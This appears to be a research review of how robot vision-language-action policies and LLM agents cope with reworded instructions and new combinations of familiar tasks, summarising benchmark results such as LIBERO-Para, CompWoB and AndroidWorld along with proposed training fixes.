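In *Rephrase Before You Act*, Watts and Cui (2026) tested two vision-language-action models (VLAs) in simulation. The first, π₀, was fine-tuned on Bridge, a collection of demonstrations with a small robot arm, and its training included rewordings of each instruction. The second, its successor π₀.₅, was fine-tuned on 40 of LIBERO's 130 tasks.

The researchers looked for single-edit swings, which are pairs of phrasings for the same task that differ by one edit and have significantly different success rates. π₀.₅ turned on a stove in 100% of attempts when told "switch on the stove" and in 2% when told "switch on the hot plate". π₀ succeeded in 69% of attempts when told "purple eggplant goes on the sponge" and in 8% when the word "purple" was removed.

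Specific everyday names generally worked better than broad ones such as "can", "drink" or "thing". Replacing "plate" with "dish" lowered success by 19 percentage points for π₀ and 56 for π₀.₅. Other effects are harder to predict. Calling the eggplant purple raised success by 61 points on one task and lowered it by 30 on another. Changing "Pepsi" to "pepsi" raised success by 44 points, although the two sound the same.

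### Searching for the best phrase

To estimate how much wording holds a policy back, Watts and Cui compare each task's standard instruction with the best rewording. Let S_t(ℓ) be the policy's success rate on task t with instruction ℓ, let ℓ_t be the standard instruction, and let L_t be all the wordings that keep the goal. The headroom is

headroom = max S_t(ℓ) − S_t(ℓ_t), with the maximum over all ℓ in L_t

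Nobody can test every wording, so they approximate the maximum with an oracle phrase search. "Oracle" here means that the search uses test results a real user wouldn't have. It works as follows:

1. A vision-language model writes 16 rephrasings of the task.
2. The robot attempts the task several times with each one.
3. The model sees the scores and writes 16 more, for three rounds in total.
4. The researchers take the best-scoring phrase and measure its success rate again.

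The search for π₀ covered 12 tasks. In five of them, every noun in the standard instruction also appears in Bridge's training instructions. The other seven instructions each contain at least one noun that doesn't. With standard wording, success was 21 points lower on those seven tasks. Using the best phrase for each task reduced the gap to 3 points.

The results for π₀.₅ were very different. The table includes success with deliberately convoluted wording.

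| LIBERO tasks | Standard wording | Convoluted wording | Best phrase found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tasks from fine-tuning | 97% | 47% | 99% |
| 18 tasks outside fine-tuning | 52% | 48% | 66% |

The best phrases narrowed the gap between familiar and new tasks by about a quarter, from 45 points to 33. The robot still failed in a third of its attempts at new tasks. The search may have overlooked better wordings, but most of these failures more likely came from missing skills.

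Convoluted wording halved success on the fine-tuned tasks but made no measurable difference on the others. Watts and Cui suggest that π₀.₅ responds to language only where it was trained to. This fits the earlier evidence that robots often infer a task from the scene, since LIBERO's additional tasks use many different scenes.

But the word "only" is too strong, because the best phrases raised success on new tasks by 14 points. Missing skills could also make wording seem unimportant, since a robot that can't do a task will fail however the user words the request. Testing the robot with wrong instructions on these tasks would help separate the explanations.

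### How far to trust the search

Watts and Cui compared 426 pairs of phrasings for π₀.₅ without correcting for the number of comparisons. At their 5% threshold, about 21 pairs would appear significant even if wording had no effect. The missing correction hardly matters for the fine-tuned tasks, where 44% of pairs differed significantly, or for the largest differences, since a gap of 40 points with 50 attempts per phrase would remain significant after a strict correction. But only 5% of the pairs from new tasks differed significantly, about as many as expected by chance.

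They also removed eight of the 23 significant sets of phrases because the less successful wording was ambiguous. In a scene with several bottles, for example, a robot told to move "the bottle" may fail because it can't tell which one the user means.

Picking the best of 48 scores usually exaggerates the benefit, because the top score may be partly due to luck. Watts and Cui retested the winning phrases to check for this. π₀ improved by the same amount on six arrangements of objects that were not used to select the phrases.

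A larger problem is that the search covered only wording. Robots are also sensitive to camera angles and the positions of objects, so a search for the best camera angle might have narrowed the same gap. The result shows that a better phrase was often enough for success, but not that the original phrase was the only cause of failure.

Better wording can also make up for poor vision. Adding "black" before "keyboard" raised π₀'s success by 42 points. The model may not have learned the word "keyboard", or it may have had trouble recognising keyboards and used the colour to find one.

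The way Watts and Cui chose π₀'s new tasks also favours wording as an explanation. They classified tasks as new because the nouns were unfamiliar, but the robot mostly had to pick things up and put them down, which were familiar movements. Wording would probably explain less of the failure on tasks such as folding or pouring if the robot had never practised those movements. The 45-point gap for π₀.₅ is a better guide to new tasks in general, because its fine-tuning included none of those tasks.

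### Rewriting requests with rules

Watts and Cui used the patterns they found to improve π₀ without retraining it. They scored 5,453 phrasings from tasks outside the test set and had Anthropic's Claude condense the results into 10 to 20 rules, such as keeping "plate" and never using "dish". A language model then applies the rules to each request once, before the robot moves.

The rules rest partly on indirect evidence because most of the scored tasks couldn't run in simulation. For those tasks, the researchers compared the robot's predicted gripper movements with a human demonstration, a measure that had a 0.54 correlation with success.

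Thirty-seven people aged 11 to 85 watched videos of the tasks and wrote down how they would ask for them. π₀ succeeded in 23.0% of attempts with these requests, compared with 36.1% with standard instructions. The rules raised success rates on human-written, machine-written and convoluted requests by 16% to 27% in relative terms, or about 4 to 6.5 percentage points from starting rates of 23% to 26%. The robot still failed in about 70% of attempts.

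Part of the gain came from simply rewriting the requests. Rewriting with the rules added 23% to 29% over a language model's rewriting without them on convoluted requests, but only 6% to 11% on human-written ones.

In a second test, with π₀.₅, similar rules raised success on machine-written rewordings of tasks the model was fine-tuned on from 93.6% to 97.8%, but made no difference on new tasks. Much of the improvement came from a few substitutions. About nine of the 200 test phrases contained "hot plate", "hotplate" or "burner", and changing these words to "stove" raised success on those phrases by 45 percentage points.

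### Familiar tasks in new words

In *LIBERO-Para*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of wording on tasks the robots had already learned. (They are a separate group from the ALFWorld-Para researchers.) They reworded the instructions for the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks, which share one scene.

The benchmark has 4,092 paraphrases of 43 types. Three types change only the name of an object, ten change only how the request describes the action, and thirty combine the two. For example, "Turn on the stove" can become "turn on the cooktop", "go to the stove and turn it on" or "the stove is still off". Fifteen people checked 205 of the paraphrases, and a majority accepted all but one.

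An ordinary success rate counts a trivial rewording as much as a difficult one. The researchers therefore propose PRIDE, a score that gives more weight to paraphrases that differ more from the original. It combines two similarities:

S_K = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(e(oᵢ), e(pⱼ))

S_T = 1 − TED(T_O, T_P) / (|T_O| + |T_P|)

S_K compares the words. For each of the n content words oᵢ in the original, it finds the most similar word pⱼ in the paraphrase, where e gives a word's vector. S_T compares the grammar. T_O and T_P are tree diagrams of the two sentences, TED is the number of edits needed to turn one tree into the other, and |T| is the number of points in a tree. The distance between the sentences and the final score are then

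PD = 1 − (α S_K + (1 − α) S_T)

PRIDE = 100 × Σᵢ yᵢ PDᵢ / Σᵢ PDᵢ

Here α is normally 0.5, and yᵢ is 1 if the robot succeeds with paraphrase i and 0 if it fails. "Carefully put the cream cheese in the bowl" has a distance of 0.03 from the original instruction, and "put the cheese spread in the vessel" has a distance of 0.35. A robot that succeeds with only one of these two paraphrases has a success rate of 50% either way, but its PRIDE score is 8 if it succeeds with the first and 92 if it succeeds with the second.

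PRIDE also gives the most weight to the most doubtful paraphrases. "Is the spread supposed to go in the container?" has a distance of 0.56, although a listener could reasonably answer it without moving anything. Most of the paraphrases that annotators disagreed about were indirect ones like this.

| Robot policy | LIBERO-Goal | LIBERO-Para | Absolute drop | PRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 98.8% | 76.0% | 22.8 points | 69.2 |
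| π₀.₅ | 97.6% | 71.4% | 26.2 points | 65.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on LIBERO-Goal | 97.9% | 64.7% | 33.2 points | 58.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on four LIBERO suites | 96.1% | 63.7% | 32.4 points | 56.3 |
| X-VLA | 97.8% | 62.1% | 35.7 points | 52.7 |
| VLA-Adapter | 98.2% | 46.3% | 51.9 points | 36.1 |
| π₀.₅, vision-language model frozen during training | 78.6% | 39.1% | 39.5 points | 32.0 |

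Six of the seven policies were nearly perfect with the original wording, so they had the necessary skills. Training OpenVLA-OFT on four times as many tasks barely changed how much its success rate fell when the instructions were reworded. Freezing π₀.₅'s vision-language model while training the rest made the policy worse on both the original and reworded instructions, and rewording halved its success rate. This is evidence that freezing is not enough to preserve an agent's understanding of language.

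Success fell most when a synonym replaced an object's name, and was 20 to 51 points lower than when the original name stayed in the sentence. Kim and colleagues point out that LIBERO-Goal's training instructions use only one name for each object, so a policy doesn't need to learn another.

The robots usually went wrong early. The researchers compared the path of the robot's hand in each failure with the average path in successful attempts. In 80% to 96% of failures, the hand strayed farther from that average than in any successful attempt at the task. In most failures, therefore, the robot seems to have headed for the wrong object or begun another task, and it rarely fumbled the right task.

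### Rewording hurts only where the instruction matters

Li and colleagues compared the effect of rewording with each policy's language share, the fraction of its success that disappears when it receives another task's instruction. Each cell gives the language share, followed by the change in success, in points, when the policy receives one paraphrase of the instruction.

| LIBERO suite | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π₀.₅ |
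|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97%, −38.0 | 23%, −1.0 | 27%, −1.2 |
| Object | 99%, −15.6 | 2%, −1.6 | 67%, +1.0 |
| Goal | 100%, −36.8 | 100%, −10.4 | 100%, −7.2 |
| Long | 100%, −19.0 | 8%, −3.0 | 39%, −4.0 |

Rewording the instructions clearly lowered the success of OpenVLA-OFT and π₀.₅ only on LIBERO-Goal, where all of their success depended on the instruction (a language share of 100%). A low language share guarantees a small drop, but a model with a high share may also lose little. π₀.₅ needed the instruction for two-thirds of its success on LIBERO-Object and lost nothing when the wording changed. Even on LIBERO-Goal, OpenVLA-OFT and π₀.₅ followed most reworded instructions, while the older OpenVLA lost almost half of its success.

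Li and colleagues then tried a remedy that works for language models. At each step, they gave OpenVLA the original instruction and three paraphrases, then used the proposed movement closest to the other three. Success on LIBERO-Spatial fell from 85.6% to 68.8%. With only paraphrases, success was 53.2%, not clearly better than the 47.6% with a single paraphrase. Choosing the movement closest to the others can reduce random errors, but the paraphrases all pushed the policy away from what it had learned with the original wording.

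Training on paraphrases worked much better. The researchers briefly trained OpenVLA on its old demonstrations with 210 new phrasings, and gave a second copy the same training with the original instructions. When given paraphrases, the first copy succeeded in 83.6% of attempts and the second in 50.8%. The first copy did equally well on phrasings held back from training. It succeeded in only 2.8% of attempts when given the wrong instruction, so it had not learned to ignore the instructions.

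*CoTinyVLA* also found that removing paraphrase training lowered success on reworded instructions by 12.3 points but had no effect on tests that changed the scene.

Training on rewordings can still leave gaps. Watts and Cui found 61-point swings in π₀, which had already been trained this way. Li and colleagues' paraphrases kept every reference to an object, so their held-out test is weak evidence of how a policy would handle a name like "hot plate".

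### Changing how the instruction reaches the robot

Developers can also make a policy less sensitive to wording by changing its design. In VLA-Adapter, a vision-language model processes the instruction and the camera image together. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* found that this mixing causes part of the sensitivity. Giving that model a fixed picture, while leaving the robot's main view unchanged, raised success on LIBERO-Para from 46.8% to 61.6%.

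Their method, semantic re-binding, gives the vision-language model the same sentence every time, "perform the task". The real instruction goes through T5-large, a text-only model that stays frozen during training. The researchers train an action network from scratch to combine the meaning of the instruction with the scene.

Re-binding raised VLA-Adapter's success on LIBERO-Para to 70.9%, although the training included no paraphrases. Adding T5 while keeping the original route for the instruction raised it only to 47.3%. SmolVLA, a small policy, improved from 4.5% to 49.1%. π₀.₅, which already handled rewording better, kept its original instruction and improved only from 73.6% to 75.6%.

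T5 worked well, but the frozen π₀.₅ model did poorly on the same benchmark. T5 only encodes the words, and the network after it can learn to use that encoding, whereas the frozen part of π₀.₅ also processes the images that guide the robot's movements. Freezing seems to help more when the frozen component handles only language.

In a small trial on a real robot with six tasks, the ordinary VLA-Adapter made the same movement for every instruction and never succeeded. With re-binding, it succeeded in 50% of attempts with the original instructions and 40% with paraphrases. Wording can't have been the main cause of the original failures, since the robot failed with its training instructions too.

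*CoBoVLA* (Arora, Agarwal and Agrawal, 2026) completely separates language from movement. A text encoder turns the instruction into a short code, and the parts that plan and carry out movements receive only the code. A researcher can therefore check whether the robot misunderstood a request or understood it but failed to carry it out.

CoBoVLA succeeded on 81.1% of LIBERO-Para. Its success rate was 91.0% when its encoder turned a paraphrase into the right code, almost the same as with standard instructions, and 27.2% when it didn't. These figures imply that the encoder produced the right code for about 84% of the paraphrases. CoBoVLA's training included 27,222 machine-written paraphrases, but that doesn't fully explain the result, because SmolVLA, trained on the same paraphrases, reached 36.5% on a set of episodes where CoBoVLA reached 78.5%.

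### Newer robot models

*IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested six publicly released models available in July 2026. Two of them, FastWAM and Cosmos Policy, are world-action models, which use a learned model of how a scene changes over time to help choose movements.

| Model | LIBERO-Goal | LIBERO-Para |
|---|---|---|
| UnifoLM-VLA-0 | 97.7% | 82.2% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 97.9% | 75.7% |
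| GR00T N1.7 | 99.3% | 74.3% |
| π₀.₅ | 97.9% | 71.3% |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.9% | 70.5% |
| FastWAM | 96.5% | 51.2% |

The models are nearly equal with standard instructions but differ by up to 31 points with paraphrases. UnifoLM-VLA-0 scores slightly higher than CoBoVLA, whose score Arora and colleagues describe as the best reported so far. The comparison is uncertain, because Wang and colleagues could only approximate the official test procedure for UnifoLM-VLA-0. They had also not finished verifying their procedures for Xiaomi-Robotics-0 and Cosmos Policy.

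A model's ranking also depends on which paraphrases the benchmark uses. Cosmos Policy came fifth of the six on LIBERO-Para but second on the reworded instructions in LIBERO-Plus, where it succeeded 89.1% of the time.

Even the standard LIBERO score can accidentally include a paraphrase test. Arora and colleagues found that some copies of the software read instructions from a different part of the task file, where five of LIBERO-Goal's ten tasks are worded differently. One becomes "open the middle layer of the drawer". On those five tasks, SmolVLA succeeded in 37 of 50 attempts with the usual instructions and 11 of 50 with the reworded ones. A developer who didn't notice the change could easily conclude that the robot lacked the skill.

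## Can agents carry out new combinations of tasks they know?

Suppose a household agent can reliably do two separate tasks, putting an apple in the fridge and switching off a lamp. A user tells it to switch off the lamp after putting the apple in the fridge, to put all the apples in the fridge, or to put the apple in the fridge only if the lamp is off. The words and movements are familiar, but the agent has to work out which task comes first, keep going until every apple is in the fridge, or check the lamp before acting. Handling such requests takes what researchers call compositional generalisation, the ability to combine known parts in ways that did not appear in training.

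Unlike a paraphrase, a new combination of known tasks changes the correct outcome. An agent may fail at one because it misreads the instruction, loses track of a long task, lacks a required skill or is in an unfamiliar environment. Many tests vary several of these factors at once, so a low score alone does not show why the agent failed.

### Chaining familiar web tasks

*Exposing Limitations of Language Model Agents in Sequential-Task Compositions on the Web* (Furuta, Matsuo and colleagues, 2023) introduces CompWoB, a benchmark of 50 combined tasks. Each combines two to eight tasks from MiniWoB, a set of small simulated web pages with tasks such as entering a password or closing a dialog box, and links their instructions with "and then". The prompted agents saw, at most, worked examples of the separate tasks. The fine-tuned agents had been trained only on the separate tasks, and their weights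 were fixed during testing.

The researchers also reversed the order in which the instruction mentions the tasks. For example, "Select rJ and click Submit, after clicking on the 'yes' button" means the agent must click "yes" first.

| Agents | Separate tasks | Combined tasks | Combined tasks, order of mention reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 94.0% | 24.9% | 18.0% |
| Fine-tuned | 85.4% | 54.8% | 31.0% |

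Some loss is inevitable on combined tasks because the agent has more chances to make a mistake. If an agent succeeds at each part 94% of the time and its errors are independent, it should complete two parts in a row 88% of the time and eight parts 61% of the time. The prompted agents and the best fine-tuned agent all did far worse than that. The fine-tuned agent succeeded on 95.2% of separate tasks but 61.5% of combined ones, although most of the combined tasks had only two or three parts. Combining tasks therefore caused more failures than the added chances for error would explain. The prompted agents often skipped steps in the middle.

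Chaining tasks changes the page, the number of actions and the length of the instruction all at once, so it can't show which change caused the failures. Reversing the order in which the instruction mentions the tasks isolates the effect of the instruction much better, because the page and the correct outcome stay the same. This reversal is a paraphrase test on combined tasks, and it cut the fine-tuned agents' success rates by more than two-fifths.

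Replacing GPT-3.5 with the stronger GPT-4 raised the best prompting method's score from 28.7% to 56.0% on combined tasks, and from 19.2% to 43.5% with the order reversed.

*Learning Simple Test-Time Environments for LLM Web Agents* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extended the benchmark to 600 tasks with three to eight components each. GPT-4o-mini's success rate fell from 97% with three components to 46% with eight, and Qwen3-8B's fell from 85% to 19%. If errors on each component were independent, the success rates with eight components would be about 92% and 65%. Both models are small, so these scores are a poor guide to how well the strongest agents of 2026 would do.

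The researchers then had each agent divide the page and the goal into smaller pieces, try actions on each piece in a separate simulator and use the successful attempts as examples. Success with eight components rose to 88% for GPT-4o-mini and 61% for Qwen3-8B, close to the rate expected if errors were independent. The models evidently had most of the necessary skills, but the trial runs also let them check their actions, so dividing the task may not explain the whole gain.

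### Giving the same task whole or in parts

In *Atomic-to-Compositional Generalization for Mobile Agents with A New Benchmark and Scheduling System*, Guo, Miao and colleagues (2025) tested phone agents on the same tasks, giving them either the whole instruction or a series of simple instructions that people had prepared from it. Agents given the series also had help carrying information from one step to the next.

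| Agent | Whole instruction | Divided instruction |
|---|---|---|
| M3A, prompted | 57% | 80% |
| Mobile-Agent-v2, prompted | 34% | 46% |
| Mobile-Agent-E, prompted | 31% | 46% |
| UI-TARS-7B, fine-tuned | 11% | 60% |

UI-TARS-7B completed 60% of the tasks when people divided the instructions for it, but only 11% when it had to manage the whole sequence itself. The apps and desired outcomes were the same, so the test can distinguish missing skills from trouble combining them. It can't distinguish misreading the instructions from losing track of the sequence, because dividing the instructions removed both difficulties. The percentages imply a set of about 35 tasks, so Mobile-Agent-v2's 12-point gain is a difference of only four tasks.

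A separate program can do some of the work of combining tasks. The agent M3A's success rate on whole instructions rose from 57% to 77% when Guo and colleagues added a scheduler that gave it one simple task at a time.

Developers can also train an agent to divide its work. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) studied harnesses, the software that surrounds a language model and controls what it reads, in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*. In an ordinary agent, the model rereads a growing record of everything so far, and a long record may look unlike anything in training. In their preferred design, the harness stores long text outside the model. The model writes code that passes short pieces to fresh copies of itself, so each copy gets a familiar kind of problem even when the whole task is new.

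Researchers trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights on short tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. When the model used a harness, its scores on the long versions closely followed those on the short ones. Without a harness, it improved much less on long tasks. Training on one subject also carried over to others, such as from sorting questions by type to questions about spam. The tasks mostly involved searching or classifying long texts, which are easy to divide. A household task may be harder to divide because each action changes what the agent can do next.

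### The same goal in an unfamiliar app

Mind2Web, a 2023 collection of 2,350 tasks on 137 real websites, has separate tests for new tasks, new websites and new domains, such as a different type of service. A new website changes the layout and labels as well as the request, so a lower score there doesn't show that the agent misunderstood the request. Early agents completed at most 5% to 10% of the tasks, according to Furuta and colleagues, which made it hard to compare the causes of lower scores.

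*On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents* (Li, Bishop and colleagues, 2024) introduced AndroidControl, a set of 15,283 demonstrations in 833 phone apps. Each demonstration has a general goal, such as adding an alarm for Saturday mornings, and a written instruction for every step, such as "set the hours to 6". The researchers fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2S on these demonstrations and measured how often it predicted the correct next action.

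| Instruction | Familiar kinds of data | New apps | New tasks | New app categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General goal only | 70.8% | 58.5% | 59.6% | 57.4% |
| Goal and step instruction | 83.2% | 78.5% | 77.3% | 76.8% |

Step instructions reduced the loss on new apps from 12.3 points to 4.7, so much of the difficulty was in working out what to do next. The three tests of new material overlap, because an app from a new category is also a new app with new tasks. The small differences between the columns therefore don't show which kind of novelty is hardest.

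The accuracy gap between familiar and new material grew with training. For general goals, it was under 2 points after five demonstrations and more than 11 after all 13,604, although accuracy improved on both kinds of material. The researchers estimated that an agent would need about 2 million demonstrations to complete 95% of five-step tasks in familiar conditions and 150 million in new ones. The second estimate extends the trend to about 11,000 times the data they had, so it is only a rough guide.

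Researchers still use AndroidControl, for example in *SE-GA* (2026). *Learning with Challenges* (2026) describes a version that corrects faults in the original, which had led to underestimates of agents' ability. Scores on the two versions are therefore not directly comparable. Many researchers now prefer live tests, in which an agent operates a working phone. The best-known is AndroidWorld, on which *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) reports 100% success.

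That score may not carry over to other apps. *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (Tran, Koh and colleagues, 2026) kept the instruction, starting conditions and definition of success the same but changed the app. Eleven agents averaged 38.7% on AndroidWorld's apps and 27.3% on new apps with the same functions. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell 29 points on tasks taken from AndroidWorld. The test doesn't prove that unfamiliarity caused the drop, because the new apps might be harder to use, even though people could complete every task with the same basic actions.

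Five of the agents also received a list of sub-goals. The lists raised success by 3.2 points in five categories of app and lowered it by 3.5 in the other five. AndroidControl's step instructions helped much more, probably because people wrote them while looking at the app. A program generated the sub-goals from the user's request alone, so they couldn't specify which button to press.

Agents trained on one set of apps can still complete some tasks elsewhere. *MobileForge* (2026) reports that an agent trained on AndroidWorld data succeeded on 41.0% of tasks in MobileWorld, a benchmark it had not trained on. A second agent with the same training did less well, and the paper suggests that results depend heavily on how well the starting model could already use a phone.

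### Does reinforcement learning in one environment help in another?

*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5 models by reinforcement learning in one of five text environments and tested them in all five. The table gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter model, whose weights changed during training but were fixed during testing. SearchQA involves answering questions with a search engine, and TextCraft involves making items in a game.

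| Training environment | Score there, before → after | Average change in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 28.6 → 86.5 | +4.8 points |
| SearchQA | 31.2 → 46.1 | +5.9 points |
| TextCraft | 33.6 → 80.9 | +6.7 points |
| ALFWorld | 26.6 → 92.0 | +3.1 points |
| BabyAI | 67.0 → 88.8 | −3.2 points |

The average gain was about 41 points in the training environment and 3 in other environments. Training transferred well to harder tasks in the same environment. In WebShop, training on easy tasks alone raised the score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5.

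The exceptions suggest that agents carry over both skills and habits from one environment to another. Training on SearchQA raised the WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1, and Xi and colleagues found that the agent had learned to write better search queries, which both environments require. Training on BabyAI lowered the WebShop score to 10.3. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step, and the researchers concluded that the agent had come to depend on the list.

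Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, found losses more often than gains. They first trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on recorded runs from three environments, then used reinforcement learning in one of four environments. Success fell in all 12 pairings of a training environment with a different test environment. For example, reinforcement learning in ALFWorld lowered success in SciWorld from 18.0% to 10.0%, even though both involve finding and handling objects. The two studies used different models and preparation, either of which could explain why their results differ.

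Adding irrelevant text to the agent's observations during training reduced some of these losses. One agent's success rate in ALFWorld was 21.9% before training, 17.0% after ordinary training in WebShop, and 25.8% after WebShop training with the added text. The researchers suggest that the agent learned to pick out useful information instead of relying on the patterns of one environment.

A new environment changes the instructions, goals, observations and actions all at once, so these experiments measure the overall value of training but can't show whether an agent misread a sentence. *CompoWorld* (2026) describes a more direct way to teach agents to combine tasks, which is to build training tasks from separate services whose information and effects depend on one another.

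### Training a robot to move before it reads instructions

Driess and colleagues found that an action component with random starting weights can weaken a robot's pretrained vision-language model during training. In *APT*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that random starting weights are an important reason robots generalise poorly to new instructions. A demonstration contains many images and movements but usually only one instruction, so an untrained action component easily learns to rely on the images.

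Their method builds on BayesVLA, an earlier approach that uses Bayes' rule to divide the policy into two factors:

π(a | v, ℓ) ∝ πₚ(a | v) × L(ℓ | v, a)

The first factor, πₚ, covers which movements a are plausible in scene v, and the second covers how well the instruction ℓ fits a movement in that scene. Training has three steps:

1. Freeze the vision-language model, hide the instruction and train the action component to predict movements from images.
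2. Add new layers to the action component, reveal the instruction and train the policy to use it. In the best version, the vision-language model trains too.
3. Fine-tune the policy on the robot's particular tasks.

The table gives success rates on simulated tasks in which a robot puts an object in a container. The last two rows use the same network design.

| Policy | Familiar objects | New objects | New containers | New objects and surroundings |
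|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀.₅ | 84% | 70% | 86% | 50% |
| APT without the first step | 88% | 56% | 66% | 34% |
| APT with the first step | 98% | 84% | 92% | 58% |

The first step added 24 to 28 points on the three tests with something new and 10 points on familiar objects. This is good evidence that preparing the action component helps, although part of the gain may come from the extra practice that component gets. Better object recognition could also have contributed on the tests with new objects, because they change both the words and the images.

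A test on LIBERO-PRO better isolates the effect of the instruction, because the researchers created new tasks by naming a different object in the same scene. π₀.₅ succeeded in at most 1% of attempts in each of four groups of tasks. APT succeeded in 62% of attempts in one group but only 12% to 20% in the others, so preparing the action component is far from a complete solution.

### Does robustness to paraphrase predict success on new goals?

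The most direct evidence comes from Xu and colleagues' trials with a real robot. π₀.₅ and APT had each learned two tasks: putting items in a storage box and closing it, and moving an object onto a plate or into another container. Both succeeded more than 80% of the time on each task, and new verbs and nouns barely affected their performance when they received one instruction at a time. When a single prompt asked for both tasks, APT still performed well, but π₀.₅ almost always failed, typically trying to put everything in the storage box and never moving on to the second task.

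π₀.₅ was therefore robust to paraphrase but poor at combining the same tasks. The objects were familiar and the robot had both skills, which rules out two possible causes. Misreading and losing track both remain possible, because a robot that receives instructions one at a time also learns when to start the next task. The better result for APT doesn't show that its first training step solved the problem, since the two policies differ in design and training data as well.

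In other agents too, the ability to handle rephrased instructions and the ability to handle new tasks do not always go together. LLaRP succeeded on 92% of simply rephrased instructions but on none that asked for "all" of an object. In CompWoB, the fine-tuned agents' success rates fell by a larger proportion than the prompted agents' when the instructions mentioned the tasks in a different order, but the fine-tuned agents were better at combined tasks in either order. An agent that ignores its instruction can be perfectly robust to paraphrase, but it will fail when only the goal changes.

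Good paraphrase scores are thus not enough to predict success on new goals. They could still be useful alongside other measures, because an agent that misreads "B after A" will fail however well it performs each part. To find out whether they are useful, researchers could test many agents in one environment under four conditions: separate tasks, paraphrases of those tasks, combined tasks in standard wording, and paraphrases of the combined tasks. They would also need to test each part of a combined task on its own, to check that the agent can do it.

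If, among agents that are equally good at the separate tasks, those whose success rates fall less when commands are rephrased also complete more combined tasks, then robustness to rephrasing helps predict success on combined tasks beyond what ordinary success rates predict. Testing this requires many agents, because with only 15, a correlation below about 0.5 could easily be due to chance.

An experiment could test whether learning to handle rephrased commands helps an agent combine tasks it knows. Researchers would train two copies of an agent on the same separate tasks, one with varied wording and one with standard wording, and then test both on new combinations of those tasks, in both standard and reworded forms. If the copy trained on varied wording completed more of the combinations in standard wording, learning to handle paraphrases would have improved its ability to combine tasks.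 If it did better only on the reworded combinations, developers would have to train the two abilities separately.
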